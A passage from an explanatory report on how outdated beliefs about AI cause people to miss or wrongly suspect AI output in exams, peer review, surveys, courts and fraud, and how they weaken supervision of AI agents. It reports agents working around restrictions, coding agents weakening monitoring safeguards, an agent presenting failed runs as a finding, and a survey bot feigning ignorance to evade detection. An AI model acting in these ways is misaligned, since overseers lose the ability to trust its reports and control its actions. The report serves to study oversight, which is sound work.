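The default assumption also can't explain errors in detection experiments, where people know AI is a possibility and are still often wrong. Yan and colleagues asked participants directly, after the group task, which teammates were AI, and found that their accuracy was near chance. Asking may get people to think about AI without making them better at recognising it.

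### Taking human work for AI

Outdated beliefs could also cause the opposite mistake. A reader who thinks that AI writes clumsily may blame it for a person's clumsy writing.

Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, looked at how this suspicion arises when no researcher prompts it. He collected 863 one- to three-star reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers and used a language model to find those that accused the book of being AI-generated. There were 38, or 4.4%. More than a third of the critical reviews of books about generative AI made the accusation, compared with less than 6% in each of the other seven categories, which ranged from gardening to American history.

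Some of the accusations were probably right. Reviewers of one herb guide wrote that the author didn't exist and that the photographs showed the wrong plants. Two accusations were certainly wrong, because the books came out in 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT. A reviewer in 2025 complained that the 2019 book "read like copied from ChatGPT". For most of the others, nobody knows who wrote the book, so the study can't measure how often people mistake human work for AI.

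On closer reading, two of the 38 reviews turned out not to accuse AI at all. The other 36 gave these main reasons:

| Main reason for suspecting AI | Reviews |
|---|---|
| Writing style, such as em dashes | 8 |
| No reason given | 7 |
| Shallow or generic content | 7 |
| Poor writing | 4 |
| Visible AI output, such as odd pictures | 4 |
| An author who may not exist | 3 |
| Factual errors | 2 |
| Unlike the author's other work | 1 |

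The complaints about shallow content and poor writing might come from an outdated belief that AI writes badly, but current AI can also produce a shallow book, especially for someone who wants to publish one quickly. The remarks about style suggest that the reviewers' beliefs were not outdated, since they describe ChatGPT, which these reviewers had evidently used or read about. One reviewer wrote that they recognised its "signature grammar" in *The Coming Wave*, a book about AI.

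In most of these cases, the reviewers may have understood AI correctly but underestimated how often human writing has the same traits. Plenty of human authors use em dashes or write shallow books. All six accusations against computer security books concerned guides to certification exams, which are formulaic because they must follow the exams' published objectives. Someone who makes this mistake will accuse too many human authors even if they know exactly what AI can do, so the mistake isn't a result of capability lag.

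The readers in Russell and colleagues' study made both kinds of mistake. The non-experts attributed anything in a neutral tone to AI, so they flagged many human articles. The frequent users rarely misjudged human articles, but when they did, it was often because the writer had used a word such as "delve" or "crucial".

A false accusation of using AI can hurt how readers judge a writer's work. Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024), in *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, had online workers compare human texts with AI versions. Without labels, 48.8% of choices in one task favoured the human text. When the labels were swapped, so that the human text appeared as AI-generated, 31.6% did. The texts were the same in both cases, so the swapped labels alone reduced the human texts' share of choices by about a third.

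### An experiment that could separate the causes

Outdated beliefs are the best explanation for some errors, such as Annotator 3's, and a plausible one for others. The evidence that they are the main cause is weak. Experience with AI helped in some studies and made no difference in others, and people who used AI every day could still fail to think of it.

No experiment described here has changed only people's beliefs about AI's abilities and then measured whom they took for human. Clark and colleagues came close. After their short lessons, readers relied less on ideas about what machines can't do, but the lessons also taught them what to look for, so either change could have affected their judgments. Milička and colleagues' feedback has the same problem.

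A better experiment could use casual messages. Half the readers, chosen at random, would watch a current model write a tidy message and then rewrite it, on request, with slang and typos. The other half would watch the same model do something unrelated, such as translate a menu. Neither group would get advice on spotting AI. At the end, everyone would estimate how many AI messages in a hundred contain slang, which would show whether the demonstration had changed their beliefs. The question would come last because asking it earlier would reveal the experiment's purpose.

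Both groups would then judge messages from people and from the model. Half of each would be casual and half tidy, so that slang said nothing about the source. The researchers would have to calculate d′ and response bias separately for the two styles, as an example shows. Suppose a reader has a d′ of 1 for messages of either style, but wants much stronger evidence before calling a casual one AI:

| Messages | AI messages caught | Human messages wrongly flagged | d′ | Response bias (c) |
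|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual | 31% | 7% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Tidy | 69% | 31% | 1.0 | 0 |
| Both together | 50% | 19% | 0.9 | 0.4 |

The separate rows show that this reader leans towards "human" only on casual messages. In the bottom row, the leaning looks general and could easily be mistaken for a default assumption. An outdated belief about slang is a response bias that depends on a feature of the message, so averaging over all messages hides it.

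If the demonstration corrected the belief completely, the reader would treat casual messages like tidy ones. They would catch 69% of the casual AI messages instead of 31%. But the more accurate belief would also hurt people who write casually, because the reader would wrongly flag 31% of their messages instead of 7%.

The experiment should also vary how common AI messages are. *Represented but misread* (2026) did this with language models as the judges, telling them that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts came from AI. Going from 20% to 80% raises the starting odds that a text is AI-made from 1:4 to 4:1, so an ideal judge's odds for any given text would be 16 times higher. Changing the percentage should shift response bias for both casual and tidy messages but leave d′ unchanged. With human readers, the experiment would show how much of their tendency to answer "human" comes from thinking that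 AI messages are rare.

Finally, some readers should only rate the sender, as in Zhu and Molnar's experiments, without hearing any question about AI. The three explanations then predict different results:

| Cause of the errors | Effect of the demonstration | Effect of asking about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated belief | Readers call more casual messages AI, and tidy ones change little | Readers suspect tidy messages but still trust casual ones |
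| No signal | Answers may shift, but d′ stays at zero | Readers become more suspicious but no more accurate |
| Default assumption | Little change among readers whom nobody asks | Readers start to suspect messages of both styles |

The demonstration might remind people that messages can come from AI, so the comparison group has to watch an AI model too. Calculating d′ for each reader, as Yan and colleagues did, would also help, because an average near zero could hide a few people like the frequent users in Russell and colleagues' study, who were almost never wrong.

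## What happens to institutions that rely on people noticing AI?

Universities, journals, courts and banks rely on somebody noticing if anything is wrong, or on a procedure that older AI could not get through. They rarely ask staff to guess whether a person or an AI made something. Staff may know that AI has improved and still keep an old procedure because a better one costs more. So when AI gets through, somebody may have held an outdated belief, but they may also have been busy, lacked proof or had no check to apply.

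### University exams

A take-home exam shows what students know only if they write their own answers, or if markers notice when they don't. In *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues (2024) tested the markers at the University of Reading in the summer of 2023. They set up accounts for 33 invented students and submitted 63 GPT-4 answers to psychology exams in five modules, where real students submitted 1,134 scripts. They barely edited GPT-4's wording, and the markers did not know about the experiment.

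Markers flagged four of the 63 AI scripts for suspected misconduct of any kind, and mentioned AI in only two of them. The AI scripts they didn't flag scored a little over five percentage points higher on average than the students' work. The AI scripts did worse than the students' only in the final-year module, which had just three AI scripts.

When Scarfe and colleagues told these markers about the study, nearly all said they had known that AI threatened the exams, and some had put exam questions through ChatGPT to compare its answers with suspicious ones. The department's guidance didn't assume that AI writes badly, since it told markers to look for answers that seemed "too good to be true", material the course had not taught, and references that didn't support the claims. But these signs only raise a suspicion, which a marker may not think is enough to start a misconduct case. Markers may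 therefore have suspected AI more often than they reported it, and the 94% that went unflagged reflects only what they reported.

Scarfe and colleagues write that universities kept unsupervised exams after the pandemic for reasons including cost, inclusiveness and student satisfaction. The University of Reading has since issued new advice to staff and students, according to its *AI generated exam answers go undetected in real world blind test*.

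Markers also seldom noticed AI in later tests. In *The impact of generative AI on academic integrity of authentic assessments*, Kofinas, Tsay and Pike (2025) gave markers at two British universities student assignments, versions that ChatGPT 3.5 had modified, and assignments it had written entirely. The markers generally couldn't tell which were which. Suspicion also changed how they marked, and could lead them to doubt genuine work as well as to miss AI.

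*Assessing GPT Performance in a Proof-Based University-Level Course Under Blind Grading* (Ding, Soldà and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at ETH Zurich mixed AI solutions in with students' answers to two take-home exams on algorithms. The raw AI solutions were easy to recognise, so the researchers removed restated questions, surplus headings and most bullet points. After that, only one grader reported having been suspicious. The others said they couldn't tell the AI solutions from students' work even after learning which they were. A student could remove the same formatting cues just as easily. OpenAI's o1-preview passed both exams, while GPT-4o narrowly failed both.

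Handwriting removes even more cues. Walker, Kalaydzhieva and colleagues copied ChatGPT's answers by hand into 40 exam scripts for *Generative AI performance in core undergraduate mathematics* (2025). The scripts averaged 71.1 out of 100, against the students' 69.1. The researchers were testing marks rather than detection, and students could not have used ChatGPT in these exams because they were supervised. But the result shows that a marker trying to spot AI would gain little from looking for poor work.

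In 2026, Roberto Serrano, an economics professor at Brown University, noticed signs of AI use in his midterm exam. After a shooting on campus, he had made the midterm a take-home for the first time. It was closed-book, but he relied on students' honour to enforce that. Enrolment rose from the usual 30 or so to 86 after he announced the format. The average score was 96 out of 100, and many papers used the same roundabout proof that ChatGPT produced when Serrano gave it the questions. He then made the final exam supervised, and 27 students dropped the course or skipped the final.

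*What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (Topaz and Bahl, 2026) analysed the marks of the 59 who stayed. Their average fell from 95.7 on the midterm to 48.8 on the final. More tellingly, the correlation between a student's two marks was only 0.06, whereas Topaz and Bahl would have expected 0.4 to 0.7 if both exams had measured the same ability. AI answers on the midterm would explain this, but so would a final that tested largely different material, and the marks can't show which students cheated, if any did.

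Serrano cancelled the midterm results. His suspicion had led him to change the exam, but it was not enough to prove a case against anyone. Other universities are also giving up on noticing AI use. Topaz and Bahl report that scheduled take-home finals at Princeton fell from 168 in spring 2025 to 49 a year later.

### Papers and peer reviews

Journals rely on experts, who often fail to recognise machine-written work in their own field. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 detection studies from 2025 and 2026, several of them with professional readers. Twenty oral surgeons correctly judged who had written full-length manuscripts 54% of the time. Medical school admissions readers correctly classified 56% of personal statements. University lecturers recognised 57% of AI texts and 64% of human ones, for a d′ of about 0.5. But two people who assess applicants to a physical therapy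 course identified AI statements with 97% and 99% accuracy.

Ramos concludes that people generally do no better than chance at noticing AI. The evidence is weaker than it seems, because Ramos based the margins of error on the number of readers, as if each had judged only one text. With 20 readers, even 70% accuracy would not have counted as better than guessing.

In Cheng, Lin and colleagues' *Ability of AI detection tools and humans to accurately identify different forms* (2025), five researchers sorted introductions from journal articles in their field into five levels of AI involvement. They were right 19% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. They called 13 of the 30 human introductions entirely AI-written, but only three of the 30 that ChatGPT had written from a title alone. These researchers were quite willing to suspect AI, but they suspected the wrong texts. Five readers are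 too few to say much about researchers in general.

AI also writes some of the reviews that decide whether a paper is accepted. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, examined all 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. Detection software had labelled 21% of them AI-generated. *Are we still able to recognize pearls?* (2026) cites an estimate that about 12% of reviews for the journal *Nature Communications* were AI-generated in 2025, up from almost none before 2022.

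The 21% may include reviews by people who did their own reviewing. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) tested the detector made by Pangram, the company behind the ICLR labels. It caught more than 90% of reviews that AI had written with little human input and wrongly flagged none that people had written unaided. But it labelled some human reviews as AI-generated when AI had only polished the prose. ICLR allowed reviewers to use AI for writing, so many of these reviews broke no rule.

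Authors sometimes notice that a review of their paper is AI-written. Baumann and colleagues checked 58 accusations of this kind, and the detector flagged the review in 86% of them. This is good evidence that some AI-written reviews are recognisable, although authors probably complain only about the most obvious ones, and some may have used a detector first.

In 2026, ICML, another large machine-learning conference, used hidden watermarks to detect AI use in peer review instead of relying on people to notice it. Authors could choose a policy that banned their reviewers from using AI. The organisers watermarked the PDFs they sent out so that a review would be likely to contain a detectable trace if the reviewer had given the file to a language model. They flagged about 1% of all reviews as breaking a ban that the reviewers had explicitly accepted, and rejected 497 papers as a result. This method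 would presumably miss a reviewer who described the paper to a chatbot instead of uploading it.

Editors treat several reviews of a paper as separate opinions, so an unnoticed AI review does more harm than its quality alone would suggest. When Baumann and colleagues had AI systems review 60 papers, the reviews of any one paper resembled one another more than human reviews did. The systems also reused questions across papers. Claude's reviews, for example, used the phrase "how does the method handle" for 21.7% of the papers. An editor who mistook three such reviews for the work of three experts might count much the same opinion three times.

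Conferences receive more submissions than their reviewers can handle, which explains much of this without any mistaken belief about AI. Still, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) remarks that many scientists think AI lacks the expertise to evaluate research, a view that may now be out of date. Forty-five scientists rated 2,960 criticisms of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, and all three AI reviewers scored above the lowest-rated human reviewer for correctness, significance and evidence. An editor who thought AI incapable of this could take a competent review as proof that a human wrote it, though no study cited here shows editors reasoning that way.

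### Online surveys

Survey researchers seldom read every answer, so they build checks into the questionnaire. An attention check might tell respondents to tick "strongly disagree" on one line, which catches people who click without reading and simple bots that click at random. Many websites also use a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out. *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence* describes the CAPTCHA as a reverse Turing test because a machine judges whether the user is human.

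In *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI agent that passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks. The agent answered as an invented person, remembered its earlier answers, and matched its writing to that person's level of education. Westwood also included questions that a language model can answer but almost no human can, and the agent avoided detection by pretending not to know the answers.

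Attention checks, which researchers use to keep bots out of surveys, depend on the outdated assumption that, as Westwood puts it, a coherent response is a human response. That was reasonable when bots clicked at random. Researchers don't necessarily still believe it, since online panels are cheap and fast, and someone may use them despite knowing the weakness. The experiment doesn't show how many answers in real surveys come from AI, but there is certainly a motive to cheat, because Westwood's agent could complete a survey for about five cents and a human respondent might earn $1.50. He wants the companies that supply respondents to verify that they are real people.

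### Photographs in court

Courts have long accepted photographs as good evidence, partly because faking one convincingly took skill. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (June 2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, tested whether people could still tell real evidence from fake. They collected 200 real photographs typical of small civil disputes, such as dented cars, spoiled food and receipts, and had six image generators recreate each one. 136 people without forensic training each judged ten real and ten generated pictures, and four AI models judged all 1,400 images.

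| Source of the picture | Called synthetic by people | Called synthetic by AI models (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-Plus | 93% | 98% |
| Hunyuan-Image-3.0 | 83% | 86% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image | 62% | 40% |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 53% | 15% |
| Flux-2-Max | 51% | 20% |
| Gemini-3-Pro-Image | 49% | 6% |
| Real photographs | 36% | 0% |

Participants were right 64.8% of the time overall. Tan and colleagues call participants' performance on images from Flux-2-Max and Gemini-3-Pro-Image indistinguishable from chance. But participants called only 36% of the real photographs synthetic, so they had a slight ability to tell these images from real ones (d′ between 0.3 and 0.4), though one far too weak to decide a case on.

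The people also rejected 51% of the real receipts, a mistake that could hurt an honest claimant. They cited creases that didn't join up and paper that wasn't a clean rectangle, both normal in a crumpled till receipt. They took roughness as a sign of AI, whereas listeners who trust a voice because it stumbles take it as a sign of a human. General knowledge sometimes helped them more. One participant rejected a picture of burnt toast with fresh tomatoes, reasoning that nobody would serve burnt food like that, while all four AI models called the picture real.

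Real fraud could be harder to spot than the fakes in the study, because Tan and colleagues used the first complete image from each generator, while a fraudster can make twenty and choose the best. The participants also knew that some pictures were fake, and they could not zoom in. No participant acted as a judge or juror, and a court also has witnesses, documents and an opposing party with reason to object. The study is therefore better evidence about refund claims than about court cases, since a shop worker may have only a photograph and a short message. Tan and colleagues cite reports of customers who sent in AI-altered pictures of rotten or damaged goods, and of staff at online platforms who said they couldn't tell.

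In one of the first known court cases of its kind, a party to a civil case in California submitted an AI-generated video of a supposed witness. The judge recognized it as fake, and the court rejected it and imposed sanctions. NBC News reported in 2025 that the judge had noticed the witness's monotone voice, blurred face and repeated expressions. These are old cues, but they still worked on a poor fake. The committee that drafts evidence rules for US federal courts had prepared a rule on deepfakes by then, but kept it in reserve because few cases had come up.

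### Payments and voiceprints

Companies often rely on employees to recognise the manager who tells them to make a payment. In January 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the company's chief financial officer in Britain. The employee suspected fraud, but put the doubts aside after a video call with several people who looked and sounded like the chief financial officer and other colleagues, and sent the fraudsters HK$200 million, about $25 million. According to CNN's *Finance worker pays out $25 million after video call with deepfake 'chief financial officer'* (2024), everyone else on the call was fake.

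The employee plausibly relied on an outdated cue. They were right to distrust the message, but they treated a video call with familiar faces as much stronger evidence, which it was until such calls could be faked. However, there is no record of what the employee believed about deepfakes, and people can know that fake video exists without thinking of it when their boss is on the screen. The payment procedure also failed, since the fraud was discovered only when the employee later checked with head office. Calling a known number before the transfer could have stopped the fraud, whatever the employee believed about AI.

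Some banks use software that identifies customers by comparing the caller's voice with a stored voiceprint. This is secure only if nobody else can produce a matching voice. In February 2023, the journalist Joseph Cox got into his own Lloyds Bank account using his date of birth and an AI copy of his voice, as he described in *How I Broke Into a Bank Account With an AI-Generated Voice*. No employee had to mistake the copy for a person, so the only beliefs about AI that mattered were those of the people who had chosen the system and kept it running.

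In July 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Federal Reserve conference that some financial institutions still accepted voiceprints even though AI had defeated them. Altman co-founded a company that verifies people by scanning their eyes, so he has a commercial interest in the alternatives. But Cox's test had given banks public warning more than two years earlier, so they more likely kept voiceprints for cost and convenience than out of ignorance. The losses from such weaknesses are hard to estimate. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, describe AI-assisted fraud as well documented but say that systematic data on its frequency and severity remain limited.

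### Forums and newsrooms

Members of an online forum usually have to judge strangers by their words alone. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. Some of the accounts posed as, for instance, a trauma counsellor or a rape survivor. The forum's rules required people to disclose AI use, but the researchers did not. In a draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?*, they wrote that no user had ever raised concerns that AI might have written the comments.

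That silence doesn't show what the members believed. No one had asked them about AI, and the forum barred them from accusing one another of arguing in bad faith, so a member who was suspicious may have said nothing. An experiment in Ramos's review, with only 21 participants, suggests that a warning can matter a lot. Participants who knew their chat partner might be an AI were right 85% of the time, while those who did not know were right 52% of the time. Even with so few participants, a gap that large points to inattention more than to a false idea of what AI can write.

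Reddit said afterwards that it had detected many of the fake accounts itself. The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, after the researchers told them about it, and the researchers decided not to publish. The following month, Reddit's chief executive announced that the site would use outside services to check whether some users were human.

Magazine editors also deal with people they have never met, such as freelance writers. In May 2025, *Wired* published a story under the byline Margaux Blanchard about couples who married inside the video game Minecraft. The writer appears not to have existed. *How WIRED Got Rolled by an AI Freelancer* (2025) explains that an editor grew suspicious when the writer could not supply the usual details for payment, but two AI detectors rated the article as probably written by a human. The magazine then investigated the story itself and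 withdrew it. Nobody had properly fact-checked it, and no senior editor had given it a final edit.

*Wired* regularly reports on AI, so its editors probably knew that AI could write a magazine story, but they skipped their existing checks. Press Gazette reported that at least six publications removed articles under Blanchard's name. Jacob Furedi, the editor of the new magazine *Dispatch*, had not been fooled when Blanchard offered him a story about a former mining town in Colorado. He could find no evidence that the town existed, and he didn't need to recognise AI prose to check.

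### A false tip to the police

AI output can also reach an institution without anybody intending it to. In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026), the tip was marked as spam. Anthropic disclosed the incident in October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), along with other cases in which Claude had acted on real websites during tests and internal work. In most of them, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

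In the incident, AI output entered a channel built for people, but this isn't evidence that anyone in the police held an outdated belief about AI or thought a human wrote the tip. A public tip website has to accept messages from strangers, and a filter or an officer can mark one as spam without considering who or what wrote it. The police objected mainly to the two months Anthropic took to detect and report what its model had done, a delay they called "unacceptable". Anthropic described the impact of the incidents as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

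## How do outdated beliefs weaken the supervision of AI systems?

Supervisors know that an AI produced the output they are reviewing, but they can still check the wrong things. Nobody can check everything an AI system does, so a supervisor's mental model of the system guides where they look, for how long, and when they accept the result.

A programmer who remembers a coding agent calling functions that didn't exist might now check that every function is real. If the latest version no longer invents functions but sometimes misunderstands the request, this check won't catch those misunderstandings, and the programmer may approve code that does the wrong job.

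Supervisors have little time to review each piece of work. In late 2026, OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). A researcher who spent eight hours only supervising could give about ten and a half minutes to each hour of agent work. Some of those hours may need no review, but the researcher has to guess which ones.

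Supervisors also need to know what kinds of failure are possible. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) mentions an October incident report from OpenAI about two internal coding agents that had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. A supervisor who thinks of agents as clumsy programmers would test whether their code works, but might never check whether they had changed the monitoring.

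As AI agents do more of the work, supervisors mainly decide when to accept it. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings. The Rundown AI describes a case in which Claude diagnosed a broken data pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair and asked an engineer whether to deploy it. How closely an engineer checks such a repair before approving it depends largely on what they think Claude gets wrong.

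### How a more accurate AI can make a team worse

In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), Gagan Bansal and colleagues showed that improving an AI system can harm the people who work with it. In their experiment, an AI advised people through 150 rounds of decisions, and they chose when to follow its advice. At first the AI was right 80% of the time. With practice, participants learned its error boundary, the line between the cases it got right and the cases it got wrong.

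At round 75, the researchers replaced the AI with a version that was right 85% of the time. Some participants got a compatible update, which made no mistakes in cases where the old version had been right, while others got an incompatible update, which did. The compatible update improved the team's performance, but the incompatible one made it worse, even though the AI had become more accurate.

The participants' knowledge of the old version caused the harm. They had learned when they could safely follow the AI, and they kept following it in those cases after the new version began getting some of them wrong. Their performance eventually settled again, so they did adapt, but the task was simple and they repeated it dozens of times. Someone who supervises long research projects might not find out for months that they had accepted a mistake.

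Bansal and colleagues measured compatibility as the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right:

compatibility = cases both versions get right ÷ cases the old version got right

Suppose a user faces 100 cases and knows exactly which 20 the old AI gets wrong. They check those 20 themselves, always correctly, and accept the AI's answer on the other 80. Then an update raises the AI's accuracy to 85%, and the user carries on as before:

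| | Old AI | Compatible update | Incompatible update |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right, among the 80 cases the user accepts | 80 | 80 | 65 |
| AI right, among the 20 cases the user checks | 0 | 5 | 20 |
| AI right in total | 80 | 85 | 85 |
| User and AI together right | 100 | 100 | 85 |
| Compatibility with the old AI | – | 100% | 81% |

After the compatible update, the team still gets everything right, and the user can save time once they notice that five of their checks are unnecessary. After the incompatible update, all 15 of the AI's mistakes are in answers the user accepts without checking. The user still checks 20 answers, but all of them were already right, so the team does no better than the AI would alone.

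A user who knew nothing about the old AI's mistakes and checked 20 cases at random would get 84 right in total with the old version and 88 with either update. After the incompatible update, this user would get three more right than the expert, so in this example outdated knowledge is worse than no knowledge.

A compatibility of 81% may sound high, but it is the lowest possible here, because the new AI makes only 15 mistakes in total. For someone who keeps trusting the AI wherever the old version was right, the share of all cases in which they accept a new mistake is:

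accepted new mistakes = old accuracy × (1 − compatibility)

In the example, this is 0.80 × 0.1875, or 15%. The measure weights all mistakes equally, regardless of how serious or easy to notice they are, so a small drop in compatibility could matter a great deal to a supervisor or hardly at all.

The researchers also simulated updates in three high-stakes fields. Training a classifier on more data made it more accurate, but its compatibility with the earlier version could be "surprisingly low". To address this, they penalised the new version more heavily for mistakes that the old one had not made. Developers can choose the size of this penalty, but a more compatible version may be less accurate.

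*Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) tried to improve that trade-off by fitting the penalty to individual users. One test treated groups such as wives, husbands and unmarried people as individual users. The best method improved the trade-off by 60.5% for wives but only 3.9% for people not living in a family, so the same method may help some users much more than others.

Language models make such problems harder to see, because they do so many different tasks that users can't learn one simple error boundary. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Accuracy at telling prime from composite numbers fell from 84% to 51%, but the June version was better at questions that require several facts. On the prime number task, compatibility, the share of the March version's correct answers that the June version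 also got right, was at most 61% (51 ÷ 84). The study didn't involve users, so it doesn't show how many people relied on the March version's strengths.

A closer human parallel is Annotator 3 in Russell and colleagues' study, whose trusted cue failed when the model changed.

### What a supervisor calibrated in March gets wrong

A supervisor's estimate of what an AI system can do can become outdated within months. In *Research acceleration* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated how often its agents completed research tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

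The rate for the shorter tasks rose by a little over three percentage points a month. At that pace, an estimate that was accurate when made would be five points too low after about six weeks and ten points too low after three months.

Success also varied by type of work. From 1 August to 18 October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run and serve models.

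Consider a supervisor whose check passes every correct result but also lets through one in five failed ones. Of 100 two-to-four-hour tasks in March, 23 correct results and about 15 failed ones would pass, so a result that passed would be 60% likely to be right. The same calculation for the other figures gives:

| Agents' work | Success without help | Chance that a result is right after passing the check |
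|---|---|---|
| Two-to-four-hour tasks, March | 23% | 60% |
| Two-to-four-hour tasks, October | 46% | 81% |
| Monitoring training runs, August to October | 79% | 95% |
| Writing serving code, August to October | 25% | 63% |

A supervisor who still used the March figure in October would think 40% of the results they accepted were wrong, when only 19% were. They would probably waste time rechecking good work. They would be far too suspicious of agents that monitor training runs, but their level of suspicion would be about right for serving code.

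Replacing the March figure with October's would correct the first mistake, but the supervisor would then expect 19% of accepted serving code to be wrong, when the true figure would be about 38%. The comparison is rough, because the figures for types of work aren't limited to two-to-four-hour tasks. But it shows that an up-to-date average can mislead someone about a particular job.

An old estimate also affects what people delegate. Suppose a task would take the supervisor six hours, checking an agent's attempt takes one hour, and a failed attempt is useless. Delegating then saves time on average if the agent succeeds more than one time in six, or about 17%. The supervisor was right to do such tasks personally in March, when the success rate was 13%. By October the rate was 35%, and doing a task personally took an average of 1.1 hours longer than delegating it would have. Because the supervisor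 had stopped delegating these tasks, they would have had little chance to see the agents improve.

A supervisor could even miss more errors as agents become more capable. In the example, about 15 failed results per 100 tasks passed the check in March. In October, about 11 would pass if the check still missed one in five failures, but about 22 would pass if mistakes had become harder to spot and it missed two in five. OpenAI's success rates don't show whether mistakes became harder to spot.

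A single undetected mistake can also affect later work. In October 2026, OpenAI withdrew three of the mathematics manuscripts it had just released because a sign error undermined one argument and the work that depended on it.

OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed what they asked agents to do, so the rise in success rates doesn't measure the agents' improvement alone. If researchers learned to pick more suitable tasks, a supervisor who kept delegating the same ones would have seen a smaller gain. If researchers moved on to harder tasks, the rise understates how much the agents improved.

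A belief about a particular weakness can also become outdated quickly. In OpenAI's interviews, researchers credited people with the ideas they discussed for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, they said Codex had helped produce key insights about pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. They still criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop", so it would have been a mistake to stop checking the agents' judgement because of those insights.

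### When supervisors expect too much

Vafa and colleagues found that people could trust a strong model on questions it then got wrong, and a supervisor who follows the news about AI could easily do the same. Epoch AI tests models on the organisation's own work, which makes its results a useful corrective. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six recent models had met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%.

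The two models roughly tie on Epoch's benchmark index, so a supervisor who relied on benchmarks might check them equally closely. But GPT-6.2 Astra needed much more correction than the other model on Epoch's real tasks.

These percentages are shares of the requirements that a human employee's work would have to meet, so work that scores 82% can still be unusable. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round in which the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both scored 65%. Epoch would have rejected or revised every output if a person had submitted it. The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that needed judgement. When asked to design a graphic, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch's style to follow.

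Another of the failures would be much harder to spot than a cluttered chart. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and set the limit on output length too low, so 22% of the runs could not return any answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models' abilities. A supervisor who read only the write-up could find it reasonable. To find the mistake, they would have to check the settings or the failed runs, and someone who thought AI had become reliable at routine set-up would have little reason to do that.

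Asking the same model to review the work may not help. In November's tests, models preferred their own output to better work by people.

AI can nevertheless do some of Epoch's work. Hong and colleagues had dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. In November, two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. A supervisor's belief about what AI can't do may therefore be outdated for one task but still correct for another.

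OpenAI's 46% and Epoch's zero passes can both be accurate. OpenAI's figure covers tasks that researchers chose to give to agents, presumably because they thought the agents might succeed. Epoch picked tasks from its staff's regular work and graded the results by hand against everything it would expect of a person. A supervisor who took either figure as a general measure of AI capability would be misled.

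AI has also improved quickly at freelance work but still fails often. The Remote Labor Index measures the share of real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and animations, that AI completes at least as well as a paid professional. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent scored 2.5% when the index began and that Fable 5 later scored 15.8%. Some of the gain came from better software around the models. A client who still relied on the original figure would underestimate the current success rate by a factor of about six, but would be right to expect most projects to fail.

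### What Article 14 asks of human overseers

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 makes effective human oversight a legal requirement for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. It would not usually cover an agent that helps with AI research. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively for as long as they are in use. As far as is appropriate, an overseer must be able to:

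- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override its output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it.

Another part of the Act, Article 26, requires organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

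Article 14 was due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. Under the timetable EU lawmakers agreed in 2026, it applies from 2 December 2027 to systems in areas such as hiring, credit and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

The EU AI Act doesn't say how often overseers need training. A single course could be enough for a system that never changes and always handles the same kinds of cases. One course could also cover automation bias and how to stop the system, since neither depends much on the version. But overseers have to understand the system they are using, and a course on last year's version may no longer describe it. One-off training therefore seems unlikely to satisfy Article 14 for a system that changes often.

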